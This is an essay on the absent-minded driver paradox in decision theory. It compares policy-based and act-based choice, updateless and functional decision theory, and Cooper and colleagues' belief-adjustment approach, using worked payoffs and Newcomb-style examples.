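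The driver can improve on the symmetric solution with a small change. If he raises q above 2/3 by a small amount d and lowers p by the same amount, the value rises by 3d^2. For instance, continuing with probability 0.77 at red and 0.57 at green is worth about 0.03 more than using 2/3 at both. But he gains only if he changes both probabilities, and an act-by-act driver considers only one at a time.

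The problem remains even without a tie between the rules. Suppose the coin is weighted so that red comes first on 60 percent of trips. "Continue at red, exit at green" is then the only best rule, worth 2.4, while the reverse rule is worth 1.6. A driver who expects to follow the reverse rule has no reason to change either act alone, because he would earn 1 if he also continued at red and 0 if he also exited at green. The reverse rule is also more stable than the symmetric solution, since small changes to both probabilities make him worse off. He finds the better rule only if he compares the two complete rules.

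The two forms of functional decision theory differ in the same way on this road. Under the act-based form, the driver at a red sign sets only his output for red, and his output for green stays the same unless his graph connects the two. Under the policy-based form, he sets both together and earns 2. Yudkowsky and Soares link the choice between the forms to problems with several agents, but with coloured signs it can also matter to one forgetful agent, unless his visits to the two signs count as separate agents.

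Ranking whole rules takes much more computation as the number of observations grows. With two acts to choose from and no randomising, there are 4 rules for two colours and 1,024 for ten. *UDT1.01* considers an agent that makes a series of observations and can respond to everything it has seen so far. If it makes one of two observations at each of ten steps and chooses between two acts each time, it has 1,023 possible histories to respond to and about 10^308 rules to compare.

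## Does choosing policies dissolve the paradox?

On the original road, the driver has only p to choose, so he doesn't have to search through a huge number of rules. The argument that choosing a policy dissolves his paradox depends on him needing little besides p.

### The case that it does

The paradox requires a plan's value in the bar to differ from its value at an intersection. A policy-based driver calculates only one value, 4p - 3p^2. It depends on the payoffs and probabilities of the three ways the trip can end, and none of these changes when he reaches an intersection. He therefore gets p = 2/3 both in the bar and at any intersection, whatever he thinks alpha is.

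This holds for many decision problems besides the absent-minded driver. Tewolde and colleagues describe a strong equivalence between choosing under imperfect recall and maximising a single polynomial. The polynomial gives the ex ante value as a function of the probability of each act at each information set, and beliefs about location do not appear in it.

The driver also doesn't need to have planned anything. Aumann, Hart and Perry write that if he chose nothing in the bar, then at the intersection "he will have some hard thinking to do". That thinking is no harder for a policy-based driver at the intersection than in the bar.

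Policy choice also fills a gap in the usual model. Piccione and Rubinstein complain that the model doesn't specify which decisions the agent can make, when it makes them, whether it can change its strategy along the way (and then change it again), or whether it can randomise. They agree with Binmore that the right way to proceed will stay mysterious "until we have satisfactory algorithmic models of the players we study". Dai's program for the driver is an algorithmic model, and it specifies all four.

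But they also say they are not surprised that the paradox disappears once specific assumptions remove the ambiguities. They complain that different scholars make different assumptions. So the question is whether the driver has to accept the assumptions behind policy choice.

### Has he assumed the commitment he needed to justify?

A sceptic can say that the best plan to make in the bar was never in doubt. The puzzle was why the driver should stick to 2/3 once he is on the road, and a theory on which he keeps evaluating plans from START seems to assume that he should.

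In Piccione and Rubinstein's program test, the driver types at each intersection whether to accept a program's answer, "continue with probability 2/3", or replace the program for good with "continue with probability p\*". When p\* = 1/3, replacing the program looks better to a driver at an intersection. But a driver disposed to replace it does so at X, the first intersection, on every trip, and his average payoff is 1 instead of the 4/3 he would get by accepting the program's answer.

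A policy-based driver treats what he types as another act covered by his policy. If p\* is above 2/3, his best policy is always to accept. If p\* is strictly between 0 and 2/3, his best policy is to accept with probability 1 - 3p\*/4, which gives the 3/4 found earlier for p\* = 1/3. He gets the same answer wherever he does the calculation, so he never contradicts himself at the screen.

The test is also a poor guide to which program is rational. Under the test, 4/9 is the only output that the driver should never replace. Suppose the program outputs 4/9 and the screen offers him 2/3 instead. On the road, keeping 4/9 seems to be worth 1.64 and replacing it 1.54, so he keeps it. But if he had been disposed to replace it, he would have averaged 1.33 a trip instead of 1.19.

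Piccione and Rubinstein admit that it is easy to find a test that 4/9 fails. One example is a screen that lets the driver override the program only at the present intersection. This is the same test as Aumann, Hart and Perry's, which 2/3 passes and 4/9 fails. Which program passes depends on how many intersections the override covers, and the earlier dispute about control was over the same question.

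Choosing a policy answers the objection that the driver will be inconsistent. It doesn't answer someone who thinks the driver should judge each act by its expected results from his current position, because it replaces that calculation with a different one.

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a post on Schwarz's blog, defends this way of judging acts. It discusses an example from a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. An agent faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque one holds 100 dollars if a reliable predictor expected her to take only that box. After choosing, but before looking, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. Her total winnings are:

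| Plan | Predicted to take one box | Predicted to take both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | 125 | -75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | 75 | 75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | 25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | 175 | -25 |

Whatever the predictor did, taking one box and betting "right" pays less than taking both boxes and betting "wrong", and taking both boxes and betting "right" pays less than taking one box and betting "wrong". A causal agent who could choose a whole plan would therefore never bet "right". But when the time comes to bet, she trusts the predictor and bets "right". Under the version of causal theory that the post favours, she takes one box and bets "right".

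According to the post, this is not a fault. She cannot control her later bet when she picks a box, so she should treat it like someone else's act. Looking at whole plans "distorts your choice situation", because it assumes control she doesn't have.

I don't think this argument weakens the case for p = 2/3 much. The driver only has to do the same calculation at Y as at X, which Aumann, Hart and Perry also assume. His choice at X doesn't have to determine what happens at Y. A causal thirder who expects to do the same calculation at both intersections has no better act than p = 2/3 at either one.

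It is more troublesome for the driver without a coin. His best policy is always to continue, but if he takes his behaviour at the other intersection as given, exiting here is worth 2 and continuing only 1. An act-based theorist can say that continuing is irrational, even though being disposed to continue is profitable. *On Functional Decision Theory* gives a similar case, in which Stormy considers blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. Donald would pay, because exposing her would hurt him more. If she knew he was irrational enough to expose her anyway, she would leave him alone. He would be better off with that disposition, but exposing her still wouldn't be sensible.

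Unlike the driver, though, Donald really does save something by paying if Stormy blackmails him. A driver who exits because exiting looks worth 2 has the same reason to exit at X, where he gets 0. He could average 2 only if he reasoned this way at one intersection and not at the other.

Another response is to concede the point about rationality and keep the advice. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the hard cases involve a consideration from outside decision theory, something like cooperating with one's past self. The driver would then continue out of loyalty to his earlier self in the bar. This makes the advice easier to accept, but it does not dissolve the paradox, since his calculation on the road would still favor exiting. It also offers little guidance to a driver who wakes up at an intersection and never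 made a plan.

### What should he believe, and how should he bet?

Dai conceded in 2009 that updateless theory was unsatisfying as an account of the driver's beliefs. He stated the difficulty more sharply in 2023 in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, writing that on the updateless view, the rival approaches to anthropic reasoning (reasoning that takes account of one's place among possible observers or moments) are really different preferences.

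Suppose the driver must state a probability, a, that he is at X every time he reaches an intersection. His penalty is (1 - a)^2 if he is at X and a^2 if he is at Y. He continues with probability 2/3, so 900 trips include, on average, 900 visits to X and 600 to Y.

If he wants to keep the total of all his penalties low, he minimises

900(1 - a)^2 + 600a^2

and states a = 3/5, the thirder's answer. If he instead cares about the average penalty on each trip, the 600 long trips count half towards X and half towards Y. Adding the 300 short ones, he minimises

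600(1 - a)^2 + 300a^2

and states a = 2/3, which is the halver's answer. He needs no opinion about where he is in either case. He only has to know how the penalties add up.

That is a good reply as far as betting goes. Any bet with definite stakes, including all those that divided thirders from halvers, changes the payoffs at the ends of the trip, so a policy can take account of it.

Dai isn't sure that choosing policies is enough. In the 2023 post, Dai says that treating anthropic reasoning as preference seems to sidestep the problem, then asks whether the view is right and where the preferences would come from. In the example, they come from whoever set the penalties. If nobody has set any and the driver just wonders where he is, choosing a policy doesn't answer his question.

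*Another attempt to explain UDT*, a LessWrong post, treats this as an advantage. It describes Dai's idea as acting as if there were no fact about which day it is when you wake up in the Sleeping Beauty experiment. On this description, you are all your copies at once until you find out. The driver could likewise act as if he were at both intersections. But there is a fact about which intersection he is at, since a passenger who had stayed alert would know it, and the driver might reasonably want to know how confident to be about it. Choosing a policy settles what he should do but leaves that question open, unless he holds that "I am at X" is not a proper event.

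### What if he learns something on the way?

The driver learns almost nothing on his trip, so he can easily stick to a calculation he could have done in the bar. In a forum exchange about Dai's post on the driver, a critic argued that this would stop working in richer cases. The critic claimed that once an agent has received information and acted on it, it should assess its present act, as Aumann, Hart and Perry recommend, instead of recomputing the best plan from the start.

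The critic's example adds a junction before the highway. A billboard there shows today's menu at the driver's favourite restaurant, Casa de Maria. If it lists chile, he wants to turn right towards Maria's. If it lists enchiladas, which he dislikes, he would rather turn left and try for Marcello's Pizza. Either way he then meets two identical intersections, and the day is too cloudy for him to tell which road he is on.

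The critic sketched this case without working it out. To add numbers, suppose that the two menus are equally likely, that the first exit is worth 0 on both roads, and that driving past both exits is worth 1. On the right-hand road, the second exit leads to Maria's, which is worth 4 with chile and 0 with enchiladas. On the left-hand road, it leads to Marcello's, which is worth 2. By the time the driver reaches an intersection, he has forgotten both the menu and which way he turned.

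A policy for this trip says which way to turn for each menu and gives one p for all four intersections. If he turns right for chile and left for enchiladas, the ex ante value is

[(4p - 3p^2) + (2p - p^2)]/2 = 3p - 2p^2

This is highest at p = 3/4, where it equals 1.125. No other way of turning is worth more than 1. So the best policy uses the billboard, and the driver can work out this policy before he has seen the menu, after he has seen it, or at an intersection when he has forgotten it.

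The driver would get into trouble by making a fresh decision at the junction. If he sees "chile" and plans the rest of the trip on that basis, he picks p = 2/3. If he sees "enchiladas", he picks p = 1. These choices would be better if he could remember which one he had made, and together they would be worth 1.17. But he won't remember at the intersections.

The critic's method doesn't lead to a different answer here, because the best plan also passes the act-based test. But that test is less selective, since a driver who always turns left and never exits also passes it, even though that plan is worth only 1.

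The objection still has some merit. The critic mentioned sequential equilibrium, a standard from game theory that requires an agent's acts to be best even at points that its plan never reaches. Ranking policies by ex ante value doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a driver can tell the intersections apart, and gets 5 for exiting at X, 4 for exiting at Y and 1 for driving past both. His best plan is to exit at X. What he would do at Y doesn't affect the plan's value, so "exit at X, exit at Y" and "exit at X, continue at Y" rank equally. If he misses the exit at X by accident, the ranking gives him no reason to exit at Y. He can fix this by allowing from the outset for a small chance of missing an exit, which makes "exit at X, exit at Y" rank higher.

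### Why judge everything from START?

START is an obvious place for the driver to judge a plan from. Nothing that depends on his choice has happened by then, and he would get the same formula if he judged the plan from that morning or a year earlier.

In some other problems, the phrase "best plan in advance" has no single meaning for a causal planner. Cooper and colleagues consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor forecasts the agent's choice from her DNA at birth. If she evaluates policies by their causal effects from any time after her birth, committing to one box wouldn't change the prediction, so she plans to take both. If she imagines choosing before she was born, and treats her genes as something her choice could affect, she plans to take one. Logical control and the evidential way of judging policies that Cooper and colleagues use both remove this ambiguity, but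 each brings in an assumption that the driver problem doesn't need.

A related worry came up in forum discussion of updateless theory. The driver got into difficulties because he used a weight, alpha, that depended on his own decision. An updateless agent also gives weights to possible histories of the world, and those might cause similar trouble. They don't in the driver's case, because the formula he maximises includes the effect of p on each history's probability. Nobody has shown that every agent can write the effects of its decisions into such a formula.

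Dai, who proposed updateless theory, goes further in a 2023 list of open problems. Dai was no longer sure that the theory was on the right track, and had mostly stopped working on decision theory. Several of the problems concern what an agent should bring to the prior viewpoint.

One is about indexical values, which refer to "me" or "now". Suppose the driver can press a button at each intersection that gives him a moment of pleasure now but spoils the rest of the trip. A driver who cares only about the present moment presses it. If he judged the whole trip from START, he would want a rule against pressing it. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* explains that updateless theory avoids such conflicts by assuming the agent has no indexical values, whereas humans seem to have them. The original driver has none that matter, because his payoff depends only on where the trip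 ends.

Another problem is how much an agent should set aside. An updateless agent sets aside what it has observed. If it should also set aside what it has worked out, such as a digit of pi that someone has offered to bet on, then it has to choose as if it had not yet done the arithmetic. Dai says it isn't clear how to make the most obvious version of this idea work. The question is especially important in "commitment races", where each of several agents gains by committing before the others do, and may commit before it has thought things through.

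Dai also describes a population of mostly timeless or updateless agents, with a few causal agents whom nobody can identify. Each agent plays a single prisoner's dilemma with a random partner. The causal agents do better because they defect against partners who cooperate. The theory also assumes that an agent can read its own source code and work out what else depends on it, which humans can't do.

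Most of these problems don't arise for the driver. He has no opponents, his arithmetic is trivial, and he can tell without reading any source code that he will think the same way at the next intersection. These problems therefore don't undermine the solution p = 2/3, but the driver's success is weak evidence for updateless theory in general, because his case leaves out nearly everything that made Dai doubt it.

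### Could he change his beliefs instead?

Cooper and colleagues ask whether an agent needs to rank policies. A causal thirder on the highway approves p = 2/3 even though he judges only his present act. Cooper and colleagues try to extend this result to problems with predictors and lookalikes by giving the agent suitable beliefs about where or what it might be.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 75 percent of the time. Taking only box B has an ex ante value of $750,000, and taking both boxes has a value of $251,000. The predictor could reach this accuracy by tossing a fair coin. On heads, it fills box B at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills box B only if the simulated agent takes box B alone.

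The agent cannot tell whether it is real or simulated, so it is in much the same position as the driver. It makes one decision after heads and two after tails. A thirder gives probability 1/3 to each of the three possibilities, which are being real after heads, being real after tails and being simulated. If the agent is simulated, taking B alone puts a million dollars in the box. If it is real, taking B alone costs 1,000. The expected gain from taking B alone is

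1/3 × 1,000,000 - 2/3 × 1,000 = 332,667 dollars

so causal decision theory now recommends it. The agent makes 1.5 decisions on average, and 1.5 times 332,667 is 499,000, which is exactly the difference between the two policies' ex ante values. The same link between totals and averages made the driver's two calculations agree.

The predictor may not run simulations, so Cooper and colleagues also offer a method that doesn't require any, called generalised generalised thirding. It starts from a dependence function, which states how some other part of the world behaves for each policy the agent might have. Here that part is the predictor, which fills B with probability 0.25 + 0.5p if the agent takes B alone with probability p. The agent gives some probability to being the predictor, weighted by how strongly the predictor responds to a small change in p.

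In this case the agent can give probability 1/2 to being the predictor's forecast and 1/2 to being itself. If it is the forecast, choosing B alone raises the chance of a full box from 25 to 75 percent, which is worth 500,000 dollars. If it is itself, choosing B alone loses 1,000 dollars. The expected gain is 249,500 dollars, half of 499,000, because the method now counts two decisions on every run.

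The main condition is that the dependence function is differentiable, so that a small change in the agent's policy has a well-defined rate of effect. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a causal agent with these beliefs can settle on a policy exactly when no small shift towards any act would raise the policy's ex ante value, so the best policy always qualifies. If the function is continuous but not differentiable, they can still approximate it with more and more simulations, and some sequence of policies that the causal agent can settle on approaches the best ones.

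As on the highway, worse policies can qualify too. In another of their examples, two twins, Dorothea and Theodora, have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora takes a drug that makes her face the choice twice without remembering the first time, and testifying either time is enough to incriminate Dorothea. Dorothea gets 5 if she alone testifies, 3 if neither does, 2 if both do and 0 if only Theodora does. If Dorothea stays silent with probability p, Theodora stays silent each time with probability

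1/6 + 2p^2 - (4/3)p^3

Dorothea can think of her sister as running three simulations of her at each awakening and copying the majority five times out of six. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation. With these beliefs, Dorothea can settle on p = 0, p ≈ 0.36 or p ≈ 0.88. Of all policies, p ≈ 0.88 is the best, with an expected payoff of about 2.19, and p ≈ 0.36 is the worst, with an expected payoff of about 1.68.

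The method extends to agents with several possible observations by treating each observation separately and holding the agent's behaviour at the others fixed. It therefore wouldn't help the driver on the road with coloured signs, who can get stuck at 2/3 when changing one probability at a time.

These may also not be beliefs in the ordinary sense. The two calculations for Newcomb's problem gave the agent a probability of 1/3 and 1/2 of being something other than its real self. Infinitely many other weights would also work, and no evidence about the predictor favours one over another. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, which may seem backwards to someone who wants to know what to believe. The simulated agent must also care about money that only the real one will receive, so the method relies on the same absence of indexical values that Dai questioned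 in updateless theory.

### Where no belief will help

Cooper and colleagues prove that their approach cannot work for every problem. In their counterexample, an agent can drink a bottle of wine that a predictor poisoned the day before if the agent's policy gave any positive probability to drinking it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine is worth -100, and leaving the bottle alone is worth 0. The best policy is never to drink.

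Suppose the agent expects to follow that policy. The wine must then be good, so if the agent is real, drinking it is worth 1 more than leaving it. If the agent is part of the prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink either way. Drinking therefore looks better overall, and the agent abandons the policy. The agent can keep the policy only if it gives no probability to being the real agent, denies that choosing to drink makes the real agent more likely to drink, or believes in a situation that the policy makes impossible. The problem arises because the dependence function switches from "no poison" to "poison" as soon as p rises above 0.

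Their results also require the agent to randomise independently each time it acts. Otherwise, the approach can fail even if the predictor only simulates the agent. In their example, an agent can pay 1 dollar for one of two boxes, and the predictor has put 3 dollars in whichever box the simulation did not take. If the simulation takes neither, the predictor picks a box at random. If the agent and its simulation randomise independently, choosing a box at random earns half a dollar on average. If they must always make the same choice, every purchase loses a dollar, and the best policy is to buy nothing. But a causal agent who expects to buy nothing thinks the 3 dollars are equally likely to be in either box, so it calculates that buying one would earn half a dollar on average.

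A driver without a coin can run into the same difficulty. Suppose the first exit pays 2 instead of 0, while the second still pays 4 and the motel 1. He can always exit, for 2, or always continue, for 1, so his best policy is to exit. If he expects to follow it, he knows he is at X, since he never gets further. He also expects that if he drove on this once, he would exit at Y and get 4. So he drives on. Changing his beliefs about his location can't stop him, because he is already certain, correctly, that he is at X. A policy-based driver compares 2 with 1 and takes the first exit.
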